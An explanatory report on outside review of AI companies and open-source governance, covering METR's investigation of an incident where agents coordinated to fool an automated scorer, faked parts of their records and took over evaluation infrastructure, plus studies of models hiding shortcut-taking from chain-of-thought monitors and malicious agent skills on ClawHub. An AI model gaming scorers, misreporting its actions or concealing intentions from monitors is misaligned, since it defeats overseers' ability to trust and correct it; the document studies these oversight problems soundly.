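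They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had used the message board, and that 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked small parts of the record, for instance by running one command while appearing to run another.

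OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, not a phase of one of the agents' projects. That agent had coordinated much of the cheating, so a report based on the first two days would have got an important part of the story wrong.

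OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators could address only seven agreed questions. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what they couldn't examine, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out that the dates exclude 19 July, when agents took over active evaluation infrastructure. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But an adviser the company engages is a weaker check than an investigator who publishes separately.

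Three people couldn't read so many long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and noze quotes them warning that they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They also couldn't question the unreleased model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI provided computing worth roughly $400,000. The company could redact non-public information, and it allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with over 100 in the private one. The investigators also edited the draft's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that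 this influenced some of their judgement calls. Investigators who depend on invitations have to consider whether they will be invited again, even if no company threatens to exclude them.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers, while Transluce and Goodfire develop tools for understanding models.

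Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, without "employee-like" access. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Disputes about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This could be the most useful part of the arrangement, because the directors who can halt a release have otherwise lacked evidence that managers hadn't filtered. The public will get less, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include some of the most worrying ones.

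Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI under strict rules on talking to staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.

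Requiring confirmation keeps rumours out of the report, but assessors who meet only approved staff could easily miss a team with important warnings. Before the Hugging Face break-in, such warnings came from a team whose observations hadn't reached the people in charge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

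OpenAI's protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and a responsible disclosure period before publication. A cooling-off period usually stops people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses. A disclosure period gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers can read about it, but it can also delay findings about a model until after its launch.

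Conflicts of interest can be hard to avoid in such a small field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and chose credible partners.

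GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended in September that embedded assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The six-week pilot by Transluce and OpenAI falls well short of this, though they intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Anthropic's external review

Anthropic requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version omits too much. But Anthropic itself determines whether a model is highly capable, under the definition it amended in July. The trust can also request a review when these conditions aren't met.

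Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic also looks for reviewers who don't depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue and reputation. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

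The executives have usually approved the report by then, so the reviewers can criticise a decision but can't easily prevent it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report. Thirty days may also be too short. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November. NPR reported that the November review, which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research, raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

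| | METR's investigation | OpenAI's embedded assessments | Anthropic's external review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six days on site, with transcripts from dates that OpenAI set | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research, with selected models and records | The Risk Report, redacted only for legal reasons, and some answers to questions |
| Independence | Unpaid, but there by OpenAI's invitation | Transluce is unpaid, but OpenAI approves its individual staff | No financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust approves the choice |
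| Freedom to disagree in public | Own conclusions, subject to redactions | Own conclusions, subject to redactions; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | Anything except confidential information |

Anthropic's reviewers formally have the most freedom, but they mostly read a report that the company wrote. They can find a weak argument, but they may not notice evidence that the report leaves out. OpenAI's assessors see more of the raw evidence but have less freedom to publish it. A company could give reviewers both freedom and access to evidence by letting trustees or independent directors choose them and having them work inside the company.

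METR appears in all three columns because it investigated the break-in, works inside OpenAI and reviews Anthropic's reports. Its experience with one company probably helps it question the other, but it will also bring the same blind spots to every review, as reviewers who share a test do. METR depends less on the companies for money because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It still needs them to grant it access, though, and OpenAI's staff may be warier of talking to it since Tomek Korbak's dismissal.

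None of these arrangements lets the reviewers block a model's release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. A company could reduce this problem by answering each recommendation in writing before launch, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

### A position shared by rival companies

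Much of this outside work depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a paper called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the paper while working at other organizations, and both later joined OpenAI.

The researchers agreed that reading this text can reveal an intention to misbehave, that it will miss some misbehaviour, and that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models this way. They asked companies to measure how well people can monitor their models and to consider how training decisions affect this. Researchers from rival companies could probably agree because they asked for so little. No company had to reveal a training method or promise to give one up, and researchers could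 sign without committing their employers.

The paper drew on experiments that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in March 2025, in which a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described similar results from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

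Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. In June, METR credited OpenAI with the same practice. Both companies have therefore gone further than the 2025 paper recommended, though either could change its practice without the other. Google's accident also shows that a company can break such a rule unintentionally, so outsiders would need training records, not just a promise, to check that the company is following it.

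OpenAI plans to give some of its assessors such records. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that METR will get training transcripts and intermediate versions of the model from its largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo Research will get records of changes made during training. The assessors could then compare what a model did with what it wrote, which would reveal an error like Google's. Without those records, good behaviour is hard to interpret. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them.

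## How open projects decide by rough consensus, vote or maintainer

METR and the other outside reviewers can criticise a company's decision, but the company doesn't have to resolve their criticism before a release. Some open projects do require objections to be resolved first, and they accept objections from almost anyone. In the invented release, volunteers argued over whether to merge code that would make it easier to get around a model's monitoring. Suppose the code also makes their tool much faster, so most of the volunteers want it, but a few think it is dangerous. The disagreement could end quite differently depending on the project's rules.

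### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, relies on rough consensus because it has no formal members and would struggle to decide who could vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how a working group's chair should establish rough consensus.

Under rough consensus, the chair asks whether anyone can't live with the proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it. The group then examines each objection. It may change the proposal, or persuade the objector that the problem is a matter of taste. Sometimes everyone accepts that the problem is real, but most people think the drawbacks of fixing it outweigh the benefits. If the chair judges that the group has properly considered the problem, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy. The chair must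 then give the objector a reasoned explanation, and the objector can appeal.

Rough consensus depends on whether objections have been answered, not on how many people are on each side. In one of Resnick's examples, a few participants warn that a protocol will congest the network, and nobody answers them. The group doesn't have consensus, even if 100 people then write that the document is ready. In another, a handful of experts have already answered an objection when the objector recruits 100 colleagues to repeat it. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair can then go ahead with five people in favour and 100 against, though Resnick admits that this decision would be very hard to make and to defend on appeal.

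The volunteers who want the faster code would therefore have to address the claim that it helps people evade monitoring, even if they outnumbered the objectors. They could show that it doesn't, change the code, or argue that the speed is worth the risk.

Resnick also rejects agreement reached by capitulation, when an objector gives up because they are tired of arguing, or by horse-trading, when two people each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal and leave both problems unsolved. An objection remains open even if the person who raised it has left. This rule guards well against the pseudoconsensus that *Robert's Rules of Order* warns about, and against reviewers with a veto who always give way. A chair who followed it would not have accepted the silence on the Challenger call as agreement.

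IETF groups sometimes hum for or against a proposal so that the chair can gauge opinion without appearing to hold a vote. Resnick recommends using the hum to decide where to start the discussion. A hum at the end can discourage a minority from speaking, and the order of the questions can change the result.

Rough consensus depends heavily on the chair, who needs enough technical knowledge to tell whether an answer is adequate and enough independence to rule against friends. It works best for technical objections. The volunteers can test whether their code defeats the monitoring, but they can't test how much risk to strangers is acceptable in return for a faster tool. An objection about acceptable risk may count as answered only because most people, or the chair, found the answer good enough.

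The IETF often falls short of this. Resnick wrote the document partly because chairs were treating hums as votes and letting majorities ignore minorities. The document is non-binding advice.

### Lazy consensus and vetoes at Apache

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports hundreds of open-source projects, uses different rules for different decisions and sets them out in its voting guidelines.

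| Decision | What it needs to pass | Can one person block it? |
|---|---|---|
| A change proposed under lazy consensus | No objection within a stated time, such as three days | Yes |
| A code change put to an ordinary vote | Three votes in favour and none against | Yes, with a technical justification |
| A release | At least three binding votes in favour, and more in favour than against | No |
| A question of procedure | More votes in favour than against | No |

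Lazy consensus saves time because nobody has to approve routine work. In its guidance for projects, the Apache Software Foundation calls it perhaps the most important way to build consensus, and keeps formal votes for the few matters that need official approval. But silence can mean either that people agree or that nobody looked at the proposal. If ten volunteers each have a 10% chance of reading a proposal closely within three days, the chance that none of them will is 35%. Apache doesn't allow lazy consensus for code changes in projects that require a review before each change.

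Only the person who cast a veto on a code change can withdraw it. But a veto is valid only with a technical justification, for instance that the change opens a security hole. A volunteer with a vote could therefore stop the faster code by showing how it helps people evade monitoring, but not by saying that she has a bad feeling about it.

Apache lets people cast fractional votes, and −0.5 means roughly that the voter dislikes an idea but can't find a rational reason for the dislike. OpenAI's testers might have cast this vote on the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which felt slightly off to them. A −0.5 doesn't block a proposal, but it is recorded, and several of them on the same proposal would be a good reason to review it again.

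Apache states that nobody may veto a release but doesn't explain why. The rule makes sense for ordinary software. People have already had a chance to veto each change, so a veto on the release would let one person reopen all those decisions. It could also delay urgent repairs. If a release turns out to be faulty, the project can publish a corrected version. In practice, a project usually cancels the vote when someone finds a serious problem, and the volunteer who prepares the release, called the release manager, generally makes the final decision.

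None of this reasoning applies to model weights. A model's dangerous abilities may appear only after training, so reviewers may find nothing to veto in any single change to the training code. The developers also can't repair copies that other people have downloaded. A project that borrowed Apache's rules for a model would do better to swap them, so that a majority vote decides changes to the code and a veto, if backed by reasons, can block publication of the weights.

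### Debian's ranked ballot

Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, lets individual developers make decisions about their own work and holds votes on the largest disputes. Under Debian's constitution (2022), voters rank the options, and every ballot includes the default option "None of the above". Ranking an option below the default means the voter finds it unacceptable.

Suppose the volunteers belong to a project with 1,000 developers, 100 of whom vote. They can merge the code as it is, or merge it but leave it off by default.

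| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Merge as it is | Merge, switched off | None of the above |
| 25 | Merge, switched off | None of the above | Merge as it is |
| 35 | None of the above | Merge, switched off | Merge as it is |

If only first choices counted, "merge as it is" would win with 40 votes. But Debian first drops any option that too few voters prefer to the default. The quorum is one and a half times the square root of the number of developers, or 47.4 here, so an option needs at least 48 such voters. "Merge as it is" has only 40, so it drops out. It would also have failed the next test, because 60 voters prefer the default to it. Merging the code but leaving it switched off beats the default by 65 to 35 and wins.

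The result would change if the project required a two-to-one majority, as Debian does to override its Technical Committee. With 35 voters against it, the compromise would need 70 in favour, so "None of the above" would win and the code would not be added. The same rule would also block removal if the code were already in the tool and the vote were about taking it out.

When several options remain, Debian compares them in pairs. The results can form a loop, as when A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Debian then ignores the weakest result, A's win over B, which leaves B unbeaten and makes it the winner.

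Debian's quorum applies to each option separately. *Quorum in the Debian Voting System* contrasts this with the usual kind, which cancels a vote if too few people take part. Under an ordinary quorum of 48, a proposal with 40 supporters and eight opponents passes if the opponents vote and fails if they abstain. Debian's rule removes that incentive because votes against an option never help it reach the quorum.

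Debian developers used the ranked ballot in 2014 to adopt a code of conduct and to decide whether the project leader could update it or only another vote of all developers could. The version requiring a vote won by 141 to 128. It beat the default by 228 to 53, and the losing version would have beaten the default by 205 to 72. Because Debian published the full results, anyone can see that the developers wanted a code of conduct but were almost evenly split about who should control it.

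A full vote takes about a month, with at least two weeks of discussion and normally two of voting. But in a project of 1,000 people, ten developers can put a decision by the leader on hold immediately by sponsoring a motion to overturn it. A quick vote then determines whether the hold lasts until the full vote. The leader can't reverse a decision a delegate has already made, or appoint a delegate on condition that they decide a particular question a certain way. The leader can still replace a delegate afterwards, much as OpenAI's chief executive can decline to reappoint an adviser.

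### Maintainer rule at the Model Context Protocol

In many open projects, one or two people have the final say. Programmers call such a person a "benevolent dictator for life". Contributors can leave and take a copy of the code with them, which limits the leader's power, but a project may still reject an objection simply because its leader disagrees.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. In July 2025, MCP adopted formal rules that let anyone propose a change to the standard by writing an enhancement proposal (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

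Under Model Context Protocol's governance rules, maintainers look after particular parts of the project. Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals, and can overturn a maintainer's decision by majority vote. The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision by either group, though they are expected to explain their reasons publicly. The leads of a working group can close a proposal that doesn't fit the group's plans, but under the project's template for working groups they must record why, and the person who wrote the proposal can appeal to the Core Maintainers.

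MCP gives maintainer seats to individuals, not companies, so a company can't claim a seat as its own, but maintainers keep their seats when they change jobs. Den Delimarsky was at Microsoft when he became a Core Maintainer and later joined Anthropic. He became a Lead Maintainer in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The only other Lead Maintainer, David Soria Parra, also works for Anthropic. Two employees of one company can therefore block a change that everyone else supports, including maintainers from competing companies.

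It would be hard to take this power away from the Lead Maintainers. Only they can propose amendments to the governance rules, and two thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve. That group has eight members, including the Lead Maintainers, so an amendment needs six votes. A Linux Foundation company must also approve it, so an outsider can block new rules but not the Lead Maintainers' use of the existing ones.

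#### A proposal on one-click installation

Delimarsky wrote one of MCP's early security proposals, number 1024, in July 2025. An MCP server is a small program that gives an AI application access to a tool, and some applications let people install one by clicking a link. The link could contain a command that the application would run on the user's computer without showing it first, so an attacker could disguise malware as a useful tool.

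Delimarsky proposed that applications show the user the complete command and get explicit consent before running it. The project accepted the proposal and included it in the version of the standard published that November. The process took about four months, and anyone can read the written proposal to see the problem and why the project chose this remedy.

MCP's rules can require consent, but the project can't force the companies that write the applications to build it in. People also tend to click through warnings, and many couldn't tell a harmful command from a harmless one. The decision probably helped careful users most. It was also easy to agree on, since hardly any honest developer benefits from hiding commands. It doesn't show how the project would handle a security measure that cost Anthropic or its competitors a lot of money.

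### OpenClaw and its marketplace

OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on people's own devices and takes instructions through messaging apps. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. A copy of the project's contribution rules lists him as OpenClaw's "Benevolent Dictator" and names other maintainers for particular areas, such as the phone apps and security.

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. Sam Altman promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source. The foundation now pays a full-time team, but according to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." OpenAI is also a major donor, and Steinberger leads a team there that works on shared product improvements. The foundation describes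 OpenClaw as neutral ground for every AI company, and OpenAI has promised to respect its independence. But if OpenClaw's interests conflicted with OpenAI's, Steinberger would be making decisions for OpenClaw while working for OpenAI.

#### Malicious skills

OpenClaw users can extend the agent with "skills", packages of instructions and code that other people publish on a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill can access whatever the agent can, including files and passwords. The Hacker News (February 2026) reported that security researchers had found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub. Almost anyone could publish a skill, since the only requirement was a GitHub account at least a week old.

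Steinberger first added a way for users to report skills. ClawHub would hide a skill automatically once more than three people had reported it. This was quick to build, but it relied on users noticing a problem, perhaps after a skill had already stolen their passwords. Four people acting together could also hide a competitor's harmless skill.

Later that month, OpenClaw began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service (The Hacker News, 2026). ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the scan finds it benign, adds a warning if it looks suspicious, and blocks it if it is malicious. It also rescans every active skill daily. Steinberger, his new security adviser and a representative of VirusTotal signed the announcement, which warned that the scans would miss some threats, especially malicious instructions in ordinary language. OpenClaw doesn't seem to have held a vote or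 a formal period for objections.

The warning was correct. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. After the researchers reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. On 1 June, OpenClaw announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to publicise them, but OpenClaw's response suggests the findings were sound. Five is a minimum, and we can't work out from it what share of malicious skills the scans miss.

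Steinberger could act within days because he didn't need anyone's agreement, which helped when malware was already stealing passwords. But the danger came from letting nearly anyone publish, a decision that a small project could also make without hearing from a security specialist. A rule requiring someone to answer objections before the marketplace opened might have prevented more harm than the fast response did.

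### Projects that publish models

Open projects that train models have to make a decision they can't correct, unlike MCP and OpenClaw, which can correct a bad decision by changing a standard or deleting a skill. Three of the projects that train models left a fairly good record of how they approached that decision.

#### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord, a chat service, and wanted to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. Anyone could join the discussion, but the founders and the people doing the work made most of the decisions about what to release.

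One founder, Connor Leahy, defended the plan in a June 2021 essay, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* He argued that safety researchers needed to examine large models directly, and that most of these researchers worked outside the few companies that had one. He also argued that well-funded groups with harmful aims could already build their own. When EleutherAI released the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, its developers added that the leading companies had little to learn from it because they already had stronger models. In the developers' view, the most dangerous information was that scaling up language models worked, and everyone already knew that.

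This is the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI and Anthropic now use. It doesn't account for people who couldn't have built a model but could easily adapt one. Two years earlier, in 2019, Leahy had made his own copy of GPT-2 as a student and announced that he would publish it, but he decided not to after talking to people who worked on safety at OpenAI and elsewhere.

Both the hopes and the fears proved partly right. Researchers used EleutherAI's 2021 model GPT-J to study how language models store facts. In 2023, EleutherAI published Pythia, a set of models with copies saved throughout training so researchers could see how abilities develop. But in 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J on posts from an extremist forum and let it post there thousands of times. Hugging Face blocked downloads of his version, but the original stayed available. In 2023, security researchers reported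 that criminals were selling a tool called WormGPT, apparently built on GPT-J, for writing fraudulent emails.

EleutherAI later worked on making open weights safer before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training. It was small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Still, a safeguard that survives further training is much more useful for open weights than a refusal that anyone can train away. Leahy had left by then to run a safety company, and he now campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI.

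#### BigScience

BigScience brought together more than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries in 2021 and 2022 to build BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and about 30 working groups handled matters such as data, ethics and law. The French government supplied the computing power.

Participants had real influence over some decisions. The organisers chose an initial set of widely spoken languages, and any group of at least three fluent speakers could add another if they agreed to help find texts in it. This rule resembles Apache's idea that a vote in favour can also be an offer to help. BLOOM ended up with 46 human languages.

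One working group wrote an ethical charter, which listed values such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility. Openness and responsibility conflicted when the project had to choose a licence, because full openness meant letting anyone use BLOOM for anything, including irresponsible uses. A group of lawyers and researchers drafted a licence that let anyone download and modify the model but banned 13 kinds of use, including harassment, medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shared a modified version had to apply the same restrictions to it.

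BLOOM's licence restricted what people could use the model for, so BLOOM wasn't open source under the standard definition, which forbids such restrictions. Critics of such licences also object that they burden honest users most. A hospital's lawyers may forbid a useful experiment because of the medical clause, while a fraudster will ignore the licence. Defenders can reply that the licence gives the developers grounds to act against a company that openly misuses the model.

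BigScience published BLOOM under this licence in July 2022. Other developers, including those of the image generator Stable Diffusion, soon adopted similar terms. No court appears to have enforced BLOOM's restrictions, so their effect on other licences is easier to see than any effect on misuse.

#### BigCode

BigCode, which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started in 2022, trained models to write code. Hundreds of researchers took part, but one employee from each company led the project, with a core team from both companies. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) records this structure, the funding and the reasons for the main decisions. The card makes it easier to see who was responsible than at EleutherAI, where much of the discussion took place in chat channels.

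BigCode's hardest dispute was about consent. The project trained its models on code published under permissive licences, but many of its authors had never expected a company to train AI on it. BigCode let programmers check whether its dataset contained their code and ask for its removal. Asking everyone for permission first would have respected their wishes better but left far less data. Removing code affects only later versions, because a published model has already been trained on it.

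The code also contained passwords, email addresses and other personal details. BigCode paid workers to label examples, then trained a separate model to find and remove them from the code. It restricted access to the labelled examples because a model trained on them could also help someone steal passwords. In May 2023, it released its model StarCoder under a licence with use restrictions like BLOOM's. The governance card was published after that release, so readers could use it to judge the project's decisions but not to influence the release.

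### Who gets heard and who pays

Openness brings in more objections. Outsiders found most of the publicly known malicious skills on ClawHub, and BigScience gained languages and legal expertise that a small team would have lacked. But the ClawHub warnings came after people had published and installed the skills.

More participation also gives maintainers more to read. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers describe contributors who used AI agents to submit hundreds of changes at once. Some copied other people's work to earn badges that made them look trustworthy. Maintainers could easily miss a valid security objection among so many submissions. They now look for evidence of thought and testing, such as a transcript of the contributor's conversation with an agent. Like Resnick's chair, they consider what contributors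 can show rather than how often they participate. Users complained when the maintainers tightened restrictions on what the agent could do, but people whom looser restrictions might harm are less likely to speak up because they often don't know they are at risk.

Persistent pressure can change who controls a project. In 2022, several accounts, probably fake, complained that XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, had only one overworked maintainer. He gradually gave more control to a helpful newcomer, who in early 2024 added a hidden way to break into other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it only because his logins had become slightly slow. Rough consensus would have given little protection once the attacker was judging the objections.

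Funders also have considerable influence, mainly over what a project can build. EleutherAI wanted to match GPT-3's 175 billion parameters but reached only 20 billion with donated computing. BigScience chose BLOOM's size to fit an allowance of about a million hours on the French government's chips. At BigCode, the companies that supplied the computing also led the project. None of these cases shows a funder overruling a safety objection. Funders may not need to, because volunteers who depend on donated chips can guess which proposals would put the next donation at risk.

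### What a fork can and can't undo

The right to fork is supposed to protect dissenters. OpenClaw had about 81,000 forks on GitHub by August 2026, but most forks belong to people who want to try the code or suggest a change, not start a rival project. Steinberger complains in the same GitHub article that many companies maintain a private copy instead of contributing their improvements. Users can also switch easily to a competitor. ZeroClaw, a separate project, can import an OpenClaw user's settings and the agent's memory with a single command. This gives Steinberger a reason to keep users happy, though perhaps more through convenience than safety.

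Forking a model is harder than forking a program. A dissenter can download BLOOM and train it a little further, but repeating the original training would take another million hours of computing. A copy of the weights is a poor starting point for someone who thinks the developers should have left out certain data, because the weights were already trained on it.

A fork also helps only people who want to do something the project has refused. If the volunteers reject the faster code, its supporters can publish a version that includes it. If they accept the code, its opponents can publish a version without it, but anyone who wants to evade the monitoring will use the original. Forking therefore works like approval in parallel, where one group's approval is enough. This helps when maintainers are unfairly blocking something useful, but it harms safety when they are right to block it.

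An open project can't recall model weights once it has released them. EleutherAI couldn't take GPT-J back from the people selling WormGPT, whereas OpenClaw could delete five malicious skills from its marketplace. A project could therefore adapt Debian's hold to weight releases. Before uploading any weights, it could publish the test results and wait two weeks. During that time, any ten contributors who gave a reason could delay the upload until a vote. To stop people from inventing contributors, as the attackers of XZ Utils probably did, the project could count only those who had joined before the tests began.

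## Whom a project's statement speaks for

In the invented release, the company announced, "We are confident that our safeguards are sufficient," although one of its testers had never been confident. Readers can't tell whether "we" means the chief executive, most of the staff, or whoever made the decision under the company's rules. Open projects have the same problem, and in many of them it's unclear exactly who belongs.

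A statement of this kind can make any of four claims.

| Claim | What makes it true | What a reader could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | The speaker believes it | The speaker's name |
| "Our members mostly think" | More than half of the members believe it | A secret ballot or survey, including how many people answered |
| "The project has decided" | Whoever has the authority decided it under the project's rules | The rule and a record of the decision |
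| "The community holds" | Most people in the wider community share the view, or accepted it through a process open to them all | A survey, or a record of objections and answers |

Claims about a company, its staff and a wider community are separate, and each can be true while the others are false. If a chief executive approves a launch that most of the staff oppose, the company has still decided to launch. Claims about a community are the hardest to check, because people disagree about who is in it.

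### What a group believes

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, the simplest account of group belief is that a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. On that account, a company could find out whether it is confident by asking its staff.

Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, argues that when people say a group believes something, they usually mean that its members have jointly accepted it. The members commit themselves together to treating the claim as the group's view, and a member who privately disagrees can still say so in her own name. In one of Gilbert's counterexamples to the idea that shared private belief is enough, every member of a philosophy department thinks that eating meat is immoral, but they all keep quiet because they fear the reaction. It would be odd to call this the department's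 view. Her account fits a team rather well when some members disagreed with a decision but committed to it anyway.

But people can jointly accept something for reasons unrelated to evidence. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines the directors of a tobacco company who all know that smoking is dangerous but jointly accept, for the sake of profit, that it is safe. If Gilbert is right, the company believes what it tells its customers and so isn't lying to them.

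Kocourek thinks he can explain the difficult cases with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of attributing to a group whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour. Outsiders could judge a company's confidence in a model by whether it lets the model work on its own most sensitive systems. But behaviour often has several explanations; a company may release a model because it considers the model safe or because it needs the money.

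In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group can have views of its own if it is organised to form consistent judgements and act on them. Majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other, a problem called the discursive dilemma, so the group's judgements can't always match the majority's view on every question. The main difficulty is that a procedure can produce a view that no member holds. For example, reviewers who all think a model is unsafe, but for different reasons, may approve it if they vote on one condition at a time. The project could then truthfully say that it had decided the model was safe, but not that most of its members thought so.

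### Who can speak for a group

According to *The Epistemology of Groups* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Lackey treats a group's speech differently from its beliefs because people can authorise someone to speak for them but not to believe for them. A group can therefore assert something that none of its members asserts.

Townsend's *Group assertion and group silencing* quotes Lackey's definition, which says roughly that a group asserts something when a spokesperson means to convey it, has authority to speak for the group on that subject, and is speaking in that role. A press officer can therefore announce a release for her company without believing that the model is safe. What she posts about the model on her private account is only her own opinion. Townsend adds that only whoever made a statement can retract it, so if a company can take back an announcement after the press officer has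 left, the announcement was the company's.

Townsend objects that Lackey leaves out the audience. He discusses an indigenous community that tried to make claims about its natural environment but didn't get the response it deserved. He thinks this kept the community from asserting anything, whereas on Lackey's account it made its assertion and others ignored it.

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, compares a spokesperson's announcement to a bankruptcy filing, which counts as the company's act even though its lawyers file it. In his view, both the group and the audience must accept the spokesperson's role. Lackey replies that sexist listeners could then take away a properly appointed woman's authority just by refusing to recognise it.

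Lackey also allows that someone can gain authority because nobody objects. In an open project, a maintainer who answers journalists' questions for long enough may become its spokesperson without any vote. This works like lazy consensus and has the same weakness, since the other members may not have noticed.

Wider communities rarely appoint anyone to speak for them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. Someone may represent people because they authorised her or can hold her to account, because she resembles them, or because she acts in their interests and responds to their wishes. Maintainers often resemble their users and serve them well, but the users haven't authorised them. Michael Saward, another political theorist, objects that Pitkin takes a group's interests as given, when those who claim to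 speak for a group help to shape what it is and what it wants. For example, the boundaries of "the open-source community" depend on who is describing it.

*The Problem of Speaking for Others* (Alcoff, 1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. Well-paid engineers who claim to speak for everyone AI affects should probably ask the same question. But if people spoke only for themselves, those without a platform might go unheard. Wendy Salkin's book *Speaking for Others* (2024) discusses people who speak for a group that never chose them. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives the example of Greta Thunberg, who speaks for her generation on climate change.

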